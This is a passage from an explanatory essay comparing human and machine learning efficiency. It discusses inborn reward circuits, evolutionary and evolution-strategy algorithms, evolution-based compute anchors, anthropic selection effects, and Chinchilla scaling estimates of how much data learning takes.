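Such a system faces an obvious difficulty. Evolution could prepare people for insects that run across their skin, but not for a phone call about a spider in the bedroom. The inborn circuits have only simple senses of their own, such as a visual centre called the superior colliculus, and they can't understand a sentence. Byrnes's theory, as Marblestone explains it, links the two subsystems like this:

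1. Something small, dark and fast moves towards a person. An inborn circuit makes the person flinch and sends a negative reward.
2. Cells in a learning area, perhaps the amygdala, try to predict the flinch from the brain activity just before it. Each actual flinch, or its absence, corrects the prediction.
3. These cells get their input from the learned model of the world, which by now includes a concept of spiders. Connections from that concept grow stronger because it is often active just before a flinch.
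4. Later, someone says "There's a spider on your back." The words activate the same concept, the cells predict a flinch, and the prediction sets off the inborn fear.

Suppose the connection from the spider concept to the predictor starts at 0, and each real encounter closes half the remaining gap to 1. After three encounters, it is at 0.875. A sentence that activates the concept then produces a prediction almost as strong as a real spider would, even though the predictor never trained on sentences.

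In this account, the learner does all the generalising. If the sight of a spider and the word for it activated unrelated cells, the fear would not spread from one to the other. The genome has to specify only the flinch, a rule that trains a predictor for it, and a connection from the predictor back to the inborn reaction. Marblestone applies the same scheme to shame. A person can dread the disapproval of a famous scientist because learned ideas about status come to predict simpler inborn social reactions.

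Some evidence supports the division. Surveys of gene activity in single cells, mostly in mice, have found many more unusual cell types in the regions below the cortex than in the cortex. Marblestone expects this, because inborn wiring needs cells with distinctive molecules so that the right ones connect, while a region that learns can use the same few cell types throughout. But the surveys don't show what the unusual cells do. Regions below the cortex also control breathing and body temperature, so many of these cells may have nothing to do with rewards.

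### The contrast with predicting the next token

A language model starts its training with a much simpler objective. It reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each one the training procedure computes:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A language model that gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 on that token, whether it belongs to a recipe or a fire warning. This loss function doesn't include inborn fears or a timetable for what to learn first. The model also predicts only the next token from earlier ones, whereas Marblestone thinks the cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, such as sound from sight, or a reflex that is about to happen from either.

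Neither difference requires a new kind of neuron or learning rule. Patel asked whether engineers could train a network to fill in gaps anywhere in text, sound and video, and Marblestone agreed that this might work. Developers also add more complicated rewards after the first stage of training. A reader commenting on *We need a field of reward function design* noted that these can come from a second language model that judges answers against a long written specification. Today's systems therefore no longer learn from next-token prediction alone, though such rewards may or may not resemble the brain's.

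### Do rewards explain why people learn from so little?

Byrnes's essay compares the 30 hours a person needs to learn to drive with the 15 years and $5 billion it took to teach a machine. Another reader replied that better rewards probably explain little of this gap. A new driver already has an evolved visual system and many years of everyday experience, and engineers have spent a century adapting roads to human drivers. Similarly, an immigrant who speaks no English would fail the British driving theory test because of the language rather than a poor reward function.

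Byrnes replied that he had never claimed otherwise. He wrote that people can found and run companies while language models can't, "but not because of their reward functions". He thinks a quite simple reward function would be enough for an AI far more capable than any human. In his view, rewards matter because they determine what a capable system ends up trying to do. If a programmer rewards a game-playing system for losing instead of winning, it will become very good at losing. Marblestone therefore takes his mechanism from Byrnes but uses it to explain why people need so little data, which Byrnes does not do.

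Byrnes thinks the missing piece is the learning algorithm. In *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, he describes the brain as a version of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. In such a system, one part chooses actions, another estimates how well things will probably turn out, and a learned model of the world helps the system plan. Engineers already have algorithms of this type, but Byrnes thinks the brain's version is much better.

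Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. A general-purpose learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with all the videos and books it can use, and then 30 hours in a real car. He says no existing algorithm would then drive like a person, because otherwise some company would have taken that much easier route. The essay attributes most of the gap to prior knowledge and scale. In the same discussion, it gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing model-based algorithm would learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. That system would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current car computer.

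Nobody has run either experiment. The absence of such a car is good evidence that no efficient general method is available, but the car would also be absent if a general method worked only at enormous scale. Byrnes's example therefore supports the efficiency claim better than the impossibility claim.

### How much would engineers have to write down?

If Zador is right, the missing part could be long, because it would include a great many wiring rules, each useful for particular skills. The genome can store at most roughly 775 megabytes, and the brain's share is probably far smaller, since much of the genome serves the rest of the body. But a genome works only inside a living cell, whose machinery helps turn it into a brain. Engineers would have to supply a substitute for that machinery or learn the finished wiring directly.

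Cannell thinks that the core is short and that repeating it makes a larger brain without making the description much longer. Nielsen's version would be more than a thousand lines of code.

Patel suggested in his interview with Marblestone that the brain's reward functions might amount to a thousand lines of Python. At 80 characters a line, that is about 80 kilobytes, or one ten-thousandth of the genome. The estimate is too low if it counts only the final instructions. A line such as "if a small dark object is approaching, flinch" needs a visual system that can detect the object, and Marblestone agreed that the genome has to build that system too. Even with such systems included, the total could be much smaller than a trained language model.

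Byrnes's missing algorithm might be shorter still, and engineers could add it to existing systems without copying any of the brain's specific drives. But a short algorithm can take a long time to find. Backpropagation fits in a few lines, yet researchers worked on neural networks for decades before it became their standard method.

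## Natural selection and the algorithms modelled on it

Natural selection produced the brain's wiring rules, rewards and learning algorithm without anyone having to understand them. Engineers who can't work out the brain's learning algorithm could therefore try copying the process that produced it. Genetic algorithms copy that process in a very simplified form, so what they leave out matters.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

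Suppose the task is to find a string of eight 1s, and a candidate's fitness is the number of 1s it contains. The population starts with four random strings:

| Candidate | Fitness | Chance of selection as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| 11010110 | 5 | 38% |
| 01001101 | 4 | 31% |
| 00101000 | 2 | 15% |
| 10000001 | 2 | 15% |

The fitnesses add up to 13, so the best string has a 5 in 13 chance each time the program picks a parent. Say it picks the top two and cuts both in the middle. The first half of one and the second half of the other make 11011101, with a fitness of 6. The two remaining halves make 01000110, with a fitness of 3. The program then flips a few bits at random. If it flips the third bit of the better child, the child becomes 11111101, which is one bit away from the goal. Another pair of parents supplies two more children, and the four children replace the old population.

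In this example the string is the solution. A real genome is more like a set of instructions for growing a body. When a mutation lengthens a leg bone, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit. A genetic algorithm that listed each part separately would need a matching mutation for each. Genes also switch other genes on and off in large regulatory networks, so a single mutation in a fruit fly can make legs grow where the antennae should be. Mutations occur more or less at random in DNA, but these networks make some changes to the body common, while others almost never appear.

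Many mutations in nature make no difference to fitness. They can still spread by chance, and sometimes a later mutation is useful only because of them. In the eight-bit example, by contrast, every flip makes the string better or worse.

The programmer also chose a fixed goal for the example, and the search ends when it reaches that goal. Nature has no such goal. Organisms are a large part of one another's environment, so when rabbits get faster, foxes face a new problem.

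### Putting the missing parts back

Tierra, a system the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, had no fixed goal. He started it with a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Copying errors supplied the mutations, and the programs competed for memory and processor time. Soon parasites appeared that were only 45 instructions long and relied on their neighbours' code to copy themselves. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and others evolved ways to take processor time from the parasites. So the environment evolved along with the programs. But new behaviours became rarer, and selection often favoured shorter programs because they copied faster.

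Avida, a later system, also contains self-copying programs, but gives extra processor time to those that perform logical operations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how a complex ability evolves. The hardest of their nine operations, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The programs had only one built-in logic instruction, and EQU requires using it at least five times, along with many other instructions in the right order. Each population had up to 3,600 programs and ran for about 16,000 generations.

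| Operations that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler operations | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed because selection did not preserve the simpler operations that EQU builds on. The organisms needed some of these operations, though no particular one was essential. Lack of searching was not the cause, since these populations tried about 21 million different genomes on average, compared with 12 million in the first row.

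Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful line of descent, mutation by mutation, through the 111 steps it took to reach EQU. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed a simpler operation and cut fitness by more than half, but EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed it. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation in this way. A search that immediately discarded every worse candidate would have missed those routes.

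This is good evidence that neutral changes and intermediate rewards matter, but not of open-ended growth, because the researchers had fixed the list of rewards. Once an organism could perform all nine operations, anything more complex earned no reward.

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and Clune, 2019) introduced a system that keeps generating new tasks. POET pairs simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses. It alters the courses, keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard, and trains a walker on each. It sometimes tries walkers on one another's courses, in case a skill learned on one course helps on another. POET solved many courses that the same training method could not solve when applied to them directly.

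*Enhanced POET* (2020) identified two weaknesses in the original POET: its set of obstacles was limited, and it lacked a general measure of open-ended progress. The new version counted the novel courses the system both invented and solved. The original's count levelled off, while the improved version's was still rising when the run ended. But this progress was narrow, because the walkers only got better at crossing rough ground.

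No artificial system has yet come close to the continued growth in complexity seen in the history of life. These systems may be missing a mechanism, but the experiments have also been tiny. Avida's populations were smaller than many ant colonies, and its world contained little except nine logic problems.

### What selection can learn

Valiant's theory of evolvability treats selection as a learning algorithm. In his model, a genome determines how an organism responds to each situation, such as which proteins it makes at a given temperature. Each situation has a best response, and fitness is how closely the organism's responses match the best ones on average. Selection acts on a limited number of mutants and depends only on these averages. A type of behaviour is evolvable if selection can get close to the best responses with a population and a number of generations that grow no faster than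 a fixed power of the problem's size.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that selection in this model can learn exactly the same things as a certain restricted learner. That learner proposes a rule and is told roughly how well it matches the correct answers on average, but never sees individual examples. This is a form of statistical query learning. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) shows how many queries statistical query learning requires.

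The restriction prevents selection from solving some problems that are easy for other learners. Suppose 100 switches are set at random, and the correct answer is whether an odd number of switches in some secret group are on. Any wrong guess at the group, whether it is off by one switch or fifty, gives the right answer exactly half the time. All wrong guesses therefore have the same fitness, and selection has nothing to guide its search through the 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups. A learner that sees individual examples can find the group by solving simultaneous equations, usually after little more than 100 examples.

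This limit applies to Valiant's model of natural selection itself, so engineers did not introduce it by copying evolution carelessly. The limit also does not rule out selection producing brains, since a brain can solve simultaneous equations even if the process that built it could not. Gradient descent, which also averages over many examples, has similar trouble with large problems of this type.

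The theory also gives some reason to think that a moving goal is manageable. In *Evolution with Drifting Targets*, Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan (2010) showed how to convert any evolutionary algorithm of Valiant's kind into one that keeps up when the best responses change slowly.

### How many bits does a generation add?

Selection adds information to a genome by removing alternatives. In an example from *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, two parents have 16 children and only two go on to breed. Selection keeps one in eight, and since 8 = 2³, this amounts to 3 bits of selection pressure. Readers of that essay disputed the idea that a species can't gain more than a few bits in each generation, because sexual reproduction changes the limit.

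The physicist David MacKay compared how fast a population evolves with and without sex in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. His model genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. Each generation produces twice as many children as the population can hold, and the fitter half survive. MacKay estimated that such a population gains about one good bit per generation without sex, and on the order of the square root of G with it.

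Take a genome of one million bits, where each bit has an even chance of being good. A typical individual has 500,000 good bits, and the standard deviation is:

√(1,000,000 × ½ × ½) = 500

The top half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the survivors of the first generation have, on average, about 400 more good bits than the population they came from.

Later progress depends on whether they reproduce sexually. With sex, each child gets a random mixture of two parents' bits, which restores most of the variation, so selection can make a similar gain again. MacKay's formula gives a steady rate of about 310 bits per generation at this point, and the population reaches a nearly perfect genome after about 2,500 generations. Without sex, each child is a copy of one parent, apart from new mutations. Selection soon uses up the original differences, and since most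 mutations to a good genome do harm, progress falls to about one bit per generation. Correcting the 500,000 bad bits therefore takes about 500,000 generations.

Sex lets one descendant combine useful mutations that arose in different families, though it doesn't make each death more informative. In an asexual population, those families can only compete. The advantage of sex is smaller when mutations are useful only in particular combinations, because mixing can break up those combinations.

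Genetic algorithms already include a simple version of sex, because they splice two parents together. They leave out a lot of biology, but sex is the part that makes the biggest difference in MacKay's model.

### Thirty random changes to a billion parameters

Even 310 bits is a small gain for a genome of a million bits. Backpropagation computes the exact slope of the loss for every parameter at once, so selection looks like a poor way to train a large network.

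Evolution strategies are a family of evolutionary algorithms that make the comparison with gradients easy. A typical version works like this:

1. Make k copies of the model and add a small random number to every parameter in each copy.
2. Score each copy on the task.
3. Subtract the average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation, so that copies above the average get positive weights and those below it get negative ones.
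4. Multiply each copy's random changes by its weight, average the results, and move the original model a small step in that direction.

On average, the step points along the true gradient. But any single step also contains a lot of noise. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, and for a model with n parameters it is roughly:

cosine = √(k / (n + k))

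With 30 copies and a billion parameters, the cosine is about 0.00017, which corresponds to an angle of 89.99 degrees. For this reason, earlier researchers used much larger populations. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes runs with 10,000 copies of a network with about 3.3 million parameters, which gives a cosine of about 0.055.

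In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) nevertheless used populations of 30 to fine-tune language models with up to eight billion parameters. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. They compared the results with those of PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that use backpropagation.

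| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) later found a smaller advantage in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on four tasks, and evolution strategies beat GRPO by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. Even this smaller advantage is surprising, because the steps evolution strategies take are almost entirely noise.

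### Why the noise does so little harm

The cosine weights errors in every direction equally, but most directions in a large pretrained model barely affect its performance on a given task. Suppose only 100 directions out of a billion matter. Noise in the others changes the parameters without changing the score. Within the 100 that matter, the cosine is √(30/130), or about 0.48, which is high enough for steady progress.

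Other work suggests that fine-tuning does depend on few directions. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned new tasks within a small random subset of directions, and one in which adjusting just 13 parameters was enough to learn mathematical reasoning tasks.

Hoy and colleagues tested the idea by measuring how far the parameters moved. If nearly all the movement is a random walk, the distance after T steps of size α should be:

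distance = α × √(T × n / k)

With their settings (α = 0.00075, T = 100, n = 4 billion and k = 30), this comes to about 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. GRPO moved the parameters only 1.0, in a direction almost at right angles to that movement. Yet when the researchers blended the two final models in different proportions, accuracy never collapsed. The extra movement did do some harm, though. After training on all four tasks in turn, the model that had moved further dropped from 77.5% to 73.8% on a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO model's score rose slightly.

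*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports an even stranger result. For much of training, all 30 altered copies were worse than the original model, but the original kept improving. Ordinary accounts of selection assume that some offspring must be better than their parent.

This is because the method compares the copies with one another. In a space with billions of dimensions, these random changes all have almost the same length, so they do roughly the same damage. If the parent scores 80 and three copies score 60, 62 and 64, the differences among the copies still show which direction is better. The averaged step is also much shorter than the changes that produced it, about one eleventh as long with the settings in this study. If damage grows with the square of the distance, the step does only about 1/120 as much.

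Averaging also helps. When Dailey and colleagues took a short step towards the best of the 30 copies and ignored the rest, the model still learned, but less well. They estimate that in a model with seven billion parameters, each unit of useful movement comes with about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement. Larger populations reduce the irrelevant movement, but in their tests, using more than about 30 copies brought little further improvement.

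The population does not have to be 30. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) argues that the size a task needs depends largely on how the reward works. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, two copies may get the same score, and comparing them then provides no information. A more finely graded score avoids most ties.

It is less clear how many good models lie close to a pretrained one. *Neural Thickets* proposes that large pretrained models are surrounded by many versions that are better at particular tasks, and that random changes to the parameters can find them. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains, but could usually match or beat them without changing the parameters, by adding random biases to the model's output scores. It attributes the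 gains to generating varied answers and then selecting or voting among them. This counts against one explanation of how random changes help, but it does not affect the fine-tuning results, where the changes accumulate over hundreds of steps.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, an algorithm that reduces the computing resources the method needs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and the standard method needs a random number for each. EGGROLL can instead multiply two lists of 4,096 random numbers to produce a full table of changes. Each table is very restricted, but adding many together removes the restriction. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that using these restricted tables adds only about 0.1% to the sampling variance at this width, and tested EGGROLL and an improved version on models with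 up to 14 billion parameters.

These results weaken the argument that selection is hopeless in large networks, but nearly all the large models had already been pretrained with backpropagation. That pretraining is probably why 30 random changes are enough. EGGROLL has pretrained a small language model without backpropagation, using only integer arithmetic, but nobody has trained a leading model from scratch this way.

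### Mutations from a language model

Random changes work well on parameters because a small change to a number usually has a small effect. They work badly on computer code, where changing one character at random usually breaks the program. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a language model to propose the changes instead.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. The system picks earlier programs from its database and asks a language model to modify them. It runs the new versions, scores them and adds the best working ones to the database. To avoid ending up with many copies of one idea, it can divide the population into separate "islands", or keep the best program of each type, such as the best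 short one and the best long one.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve often evolved programs that search for a mathematical object, rather than evolving the object itself. Running the language model takes a lot of computation, but a search program it has written can test huge numbers of possibilities with little.

Other groups have built on the design. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version, and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists newer systems such as AdaEvolve and EvoX, both from early 2026. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses a similar method to study how many 1s a grid can hold without containing a smaller all-1s grid of a given size. AlphaEvolve leaves the language model's parameters unchanged, while TTT-Discover, a rival approach, trains the model on the problem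 it is trying to solve.

In these systems, the language model plays a role similar to that of regulatory networks, making sensible variations common and useless ones rare. Engineers achieved this by training a network on code written by people, without copying any genetics. However, the goal is still fixed, and a person has to write the evaluator. This approach works well for mathematics and software, where a computer can check the result, but there is no comparable evaluator for general intelligence.

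### Does anyone have to repeat evolution's search?

If engineers had to find general intelligence by blind selection, the cost might be enormous. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated it in a 2020 report on when AI might transform the world. The report used several comparisons with biology, and this one, the evolution anchor, was the most demanding. A passage in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) gives the calculation. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, which performs about 10⁴ operations per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time:

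10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second = 10²⁵ operations per second

Animals with neurons have existed for about a billion years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is 10⁴¹ operations. A data centre that performs 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 30 trillion years to perform that many.

Simulating evolution could take even more computation. Cotra counted only what happens in nervous systems, but a simulation would also need an environment for the animals to live in. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists an estimate of 10⁶⁰ operations for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Another estimate, based on thermodynamics, is 10⁴⁵. As *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* explains, erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy, so the energy the Earth can radiate limits how much computation can happen there.

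Nobody knows how detailed the environment would have to be. A reply to the 2022 post suggests that the animals could play fairly simple games for an extremely long time. If simulating each animal's surroundings took no more computation than simulating its nervous system, including the surroundings would at most double the total.

There are also strong reasons to think the estimate is far too high. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out that much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. For example, it also shaped immune systems in response to evolving parasites. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. The same lethal mutations kept recurring, because nothing records that they failed before. An engineer could avoid much of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom say this might reduce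 the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, a range so wide that the calculation constrains little.

Engineers can also use gradients and a vast supply of text written by people who are already intelligent. At 10²⁰ operations per second, three months of training comes to about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred trillion times less than the anchor. Systems trained with that much computation or less already do many things that no non-human animal can do. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that Cotra's overall forecast, which centred on the 2050s, now looks too late.

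### The selection effect

Another objection to using evolution as evidence at all is that intelligence may almost never evolve. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The few observers in such a universe would still see that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence were common. So our existence doesn't show that one planet's worth of evolution is normally enough to produce intelligence, and a faithful simulation might have to cover an immense number of planets.

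How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were drawn at random from all observers. Every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so our own evolution is no evidence of how hard it was. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour theories on which more observers exist. That makes easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely than it seemed, enough to outweigh almost any evidence against it. Some philosophers object to settling a question about biology this way.

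Some biological evidence avoids the selection effect. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and the use of tools, and crows and elephants did so separately. Humans could have existed even if octopuses had never become clever, so the selection effect doesn't explain octopus intelligence. These cases suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal isn't extremely hard. They don't show that it's easy to evolve the first nervous system or to get from a fairly clever animal to human intelligence.

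Timing provides another clue. Suppose intelligence requires n very unlikely steps in a fixed order, and Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years. Among the rare planets that complete all the steps in time, the share that finish within the first 4.4 billion years, as Earth did, is:

(4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ

The probability of our arriving as early as we did is about 21% if seven very unlikely steps were needed and about one in five billion if a hundred were, so a long series of such steps is hard to reconcile with the timing. The same model implies that probably at most one such step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

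The calculation limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was, so a single step could still have needed extraordinary luck. That step would be a serious obstacle for engineers if it was something about how neurons learn, but no obstacle if it was the origin of complex cells, since engineers don't need cells.

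## How much data learning takes

Engineers may be able to skip most of evolution's search, but the systems they build still have to learn, and so far those systems have needed far more data than people do. Much of the case for the efficiency claim rests on this gap. The dispute is about sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

Dwarkesh Patel estimates the gap for language in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour on average. With 16 waking hours a day, the total by age 18 is:

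2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 = about 210 million words

Patel thinks leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If a word counts as one token, a model that trains on 10 trillion tokens gets about 50,000 times as much language as a person does, and one that trains on 200 trillion gets about a million times as much.

The two learners end up with different skills, though. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and obscure television programmes, and no person learns all that from 210 million words. A fairer test compares the learners after giving them the same amount of data.

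In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child has encountered by the age of 13. A harder category allows only 10 million. The best entries come close to human accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the winners of the first round outscored some models that had trained on trillions of words. But on a test of basic knowledge of the world, such as facts about objects and people, most entries in the 2024 round scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Ordering the training text from easy to hard, as a school would, also helped little.

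Today's algorithms can learn a lot of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but they learn much less about what the words describe. The comparison on grammar is also imperfect, because many entrants trained on the same text dozens of times, while a child hears most sentences once.

Networks also do well in some comparisons with animals. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* mentions experiments with chickens in virtual reality. Researchers raised newborn chicks in chambers where screens controlled nearly everything they saw, and trained transformers on simulated views from the same chambers. Like the chicks, the transformers learned to recognise an object from new angles. If networks can learn this well from little data, it is harder to explain why language models need so much.

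### Evolution, the senses and choosing what to learn

One common explanation is that evolution pretrained the brain. The genome is too small to hold a leading model's parameters, but Patel thinks it contains objectives and settings that make learning faster.

He adds that evolution can't explain why models still need so much training to learn a new skill after pretraining. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write worked examples and grading rules for each skill, while an educated person can pick up another programming language without a hundred professors. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, but a common form of reinforcement learning has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. This seems a good reply, although pretrained models do learn some things quickly. For example, they can often use an unfamiliar software library after reading its documentation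 once.

Another explanation is that children get most of their data through their senses. In 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun calculated how much visual data a four-year-old has received:

2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 waking hours = about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That was more than 50 times his figure for a language model's training text. But measurements of guinea pig retinas suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits per second, not 80, and our two eyes see mostly the same things. With both corrections, the estimate for a child falls to about 12 million bits per second. Over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before the age of 12, this adds up to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A collection of 40 trillion tokens, at roughly 4 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, or one fifteenth as much.

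Measured in bits, the child has more data than the language model. But a room looks much the same from one second to the next, so most of those bits add little new information. Patel estimates that a person's sensory experience up to adulthood is equivalent to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. A model that trains on 100 trillion tokens would get hundreds or thousands of times as much.

People blind from birth provide better evidence of how much data learning takes than any count of bits. They receive none of this visual data, yet they develop the same general intelligence as everyone else. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language mainly through touch, and earned a university degree. So general intelligence does not depend on huge amounts of visual or auditory data. It might still depend on some experience of the world outside language, since blind and deafblind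 people still move around, handle objects and deal with other people.

Experiments with machines suggest the same. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that training on several kinds of data has not greatly changed how fast models improve with scale. Robots have gained more from language models than language models have gained from robots. In the 2024 BabyLM round, no entry that learned from both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models.

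Children can also choose what to learn about, which can in principle save a lot of data. Suppose a learner has to find a boundary that could lie at any of 1,000 points on a line. If it can choose which points to check, it can halve the range each time and find the boundary in 10 checks. A learner that receives random examples needs roughly a thousand to be about as precise. But children don't seem to choose this efficiently. They will watch the same video hundreds of times, and they often press buttons more or less at random in a new game.

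### What a brain-sized network would save

Brains are also bigger than today's models. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model, a 20-fold difference. Larger networks generally learn more from each example, so size could explain part of the gap in how much data brains and models need.

A scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its computation, gives a way to estimate how much. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, and it takes its name from their model Chinchilla:

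L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to more than 400 training runs.

The computation that training takes is roughly proportional to N × D. A compute-optimal model splits a given amount of computation between parameters and data so as to make the loss as low as possible. At that point, a small shift from one to the other makes no difference. Raising N by 1% lowers the parameter term by about a% of its value, and cutting D by 1% raises the data term by about b% of its value. These changes must cancel, so:

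a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

The parameter term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together are (1 + b/a) times the data term. Unlimited parameters would remove the parameter term altogether. The data term could then grow by a factor of (1 + b/a) before the loss got any worse, which means that the model could manage with less data by a factor of:

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the original values, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this comes to about 8.5. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024, and their exponents give about 7. A network the size of the brain would save less data than an unlimited one.

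The saving also depends on the model's starting ratio of data to parameters. Companies often train a model on more data than the optimal split calls for, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that this overtraining is up to 100 times. If that means 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the optimal split, extra parameters would save much more data, because most of the model's reducible loss would come from having too few parameters.

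| Starting model | New number of parameters | Reduction in data, original exponents | Reduction in data, corrected exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 20 times as many | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| Compute-optimal | unlimited | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |
| Overtrained 100 times | unlimited | about 200 times | about 160 times |

Patel uses the compute-optimal case to argue that people must be on a different scaling curve. The calculation supports this only if the law holds far outside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. They trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A person's 210 million words are less than a twentieth of the smallest amount of data they used, and no experiment can train a network of unlimited size.

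Another problem is that the law predicts loss rather than skill. Taken literally, it implies that a network of unlimited size trained on 200 million tokens would predict text about as well as a compute-optimal model with roughly 70 million parameters trained on 1.7 billion tokens. That model is smaller than the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and GPT-2 could not reason well. But even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people. People reason much better than their text prediction would suggest, so we cannot use their loss to estimate how much data a network would need to reason as well as they do.

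*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a way for networks to learn from less data than the usual scaling curve predicts, without adding any biology. It suggests that a brain is a far larger network than its data seems to justify, and that it learns in big steps from a small, varied set of experiences. Such a learner would memorise badly and generalise well, as people do. Researchers could test this by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, with a step size that repeatedly rises to a high value and falls. The proposal is speculative, but if it worked, the Chinchilla law would describe one way of training networks rather than a limit on what they can learn from little data.

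### Prior knowledge and imagined practice

Many comparisons between people and machines involve an adult and a network that starts with no knowledge. Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps adults in a simple video game with ladders, spikes and keys. People finished the normal version in under two minutes. The researchers then removed familiar cues, for example by replacing objects with plain blocks, adding distracting blocks or turning the game on its side. When they masked all the main visual cues about objects at once, people took more than 20 minutes and explored almost at random. A learning program that had never used such cues did about as well without most of them as with them.

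Prior knowledge therefore made a difference of at least a factor of ten in this game, and probably more, because the players still understood space and cause and effect. This explains why adults learn new games quickly, but not how they acquired that knowledge in childhood from so little data.

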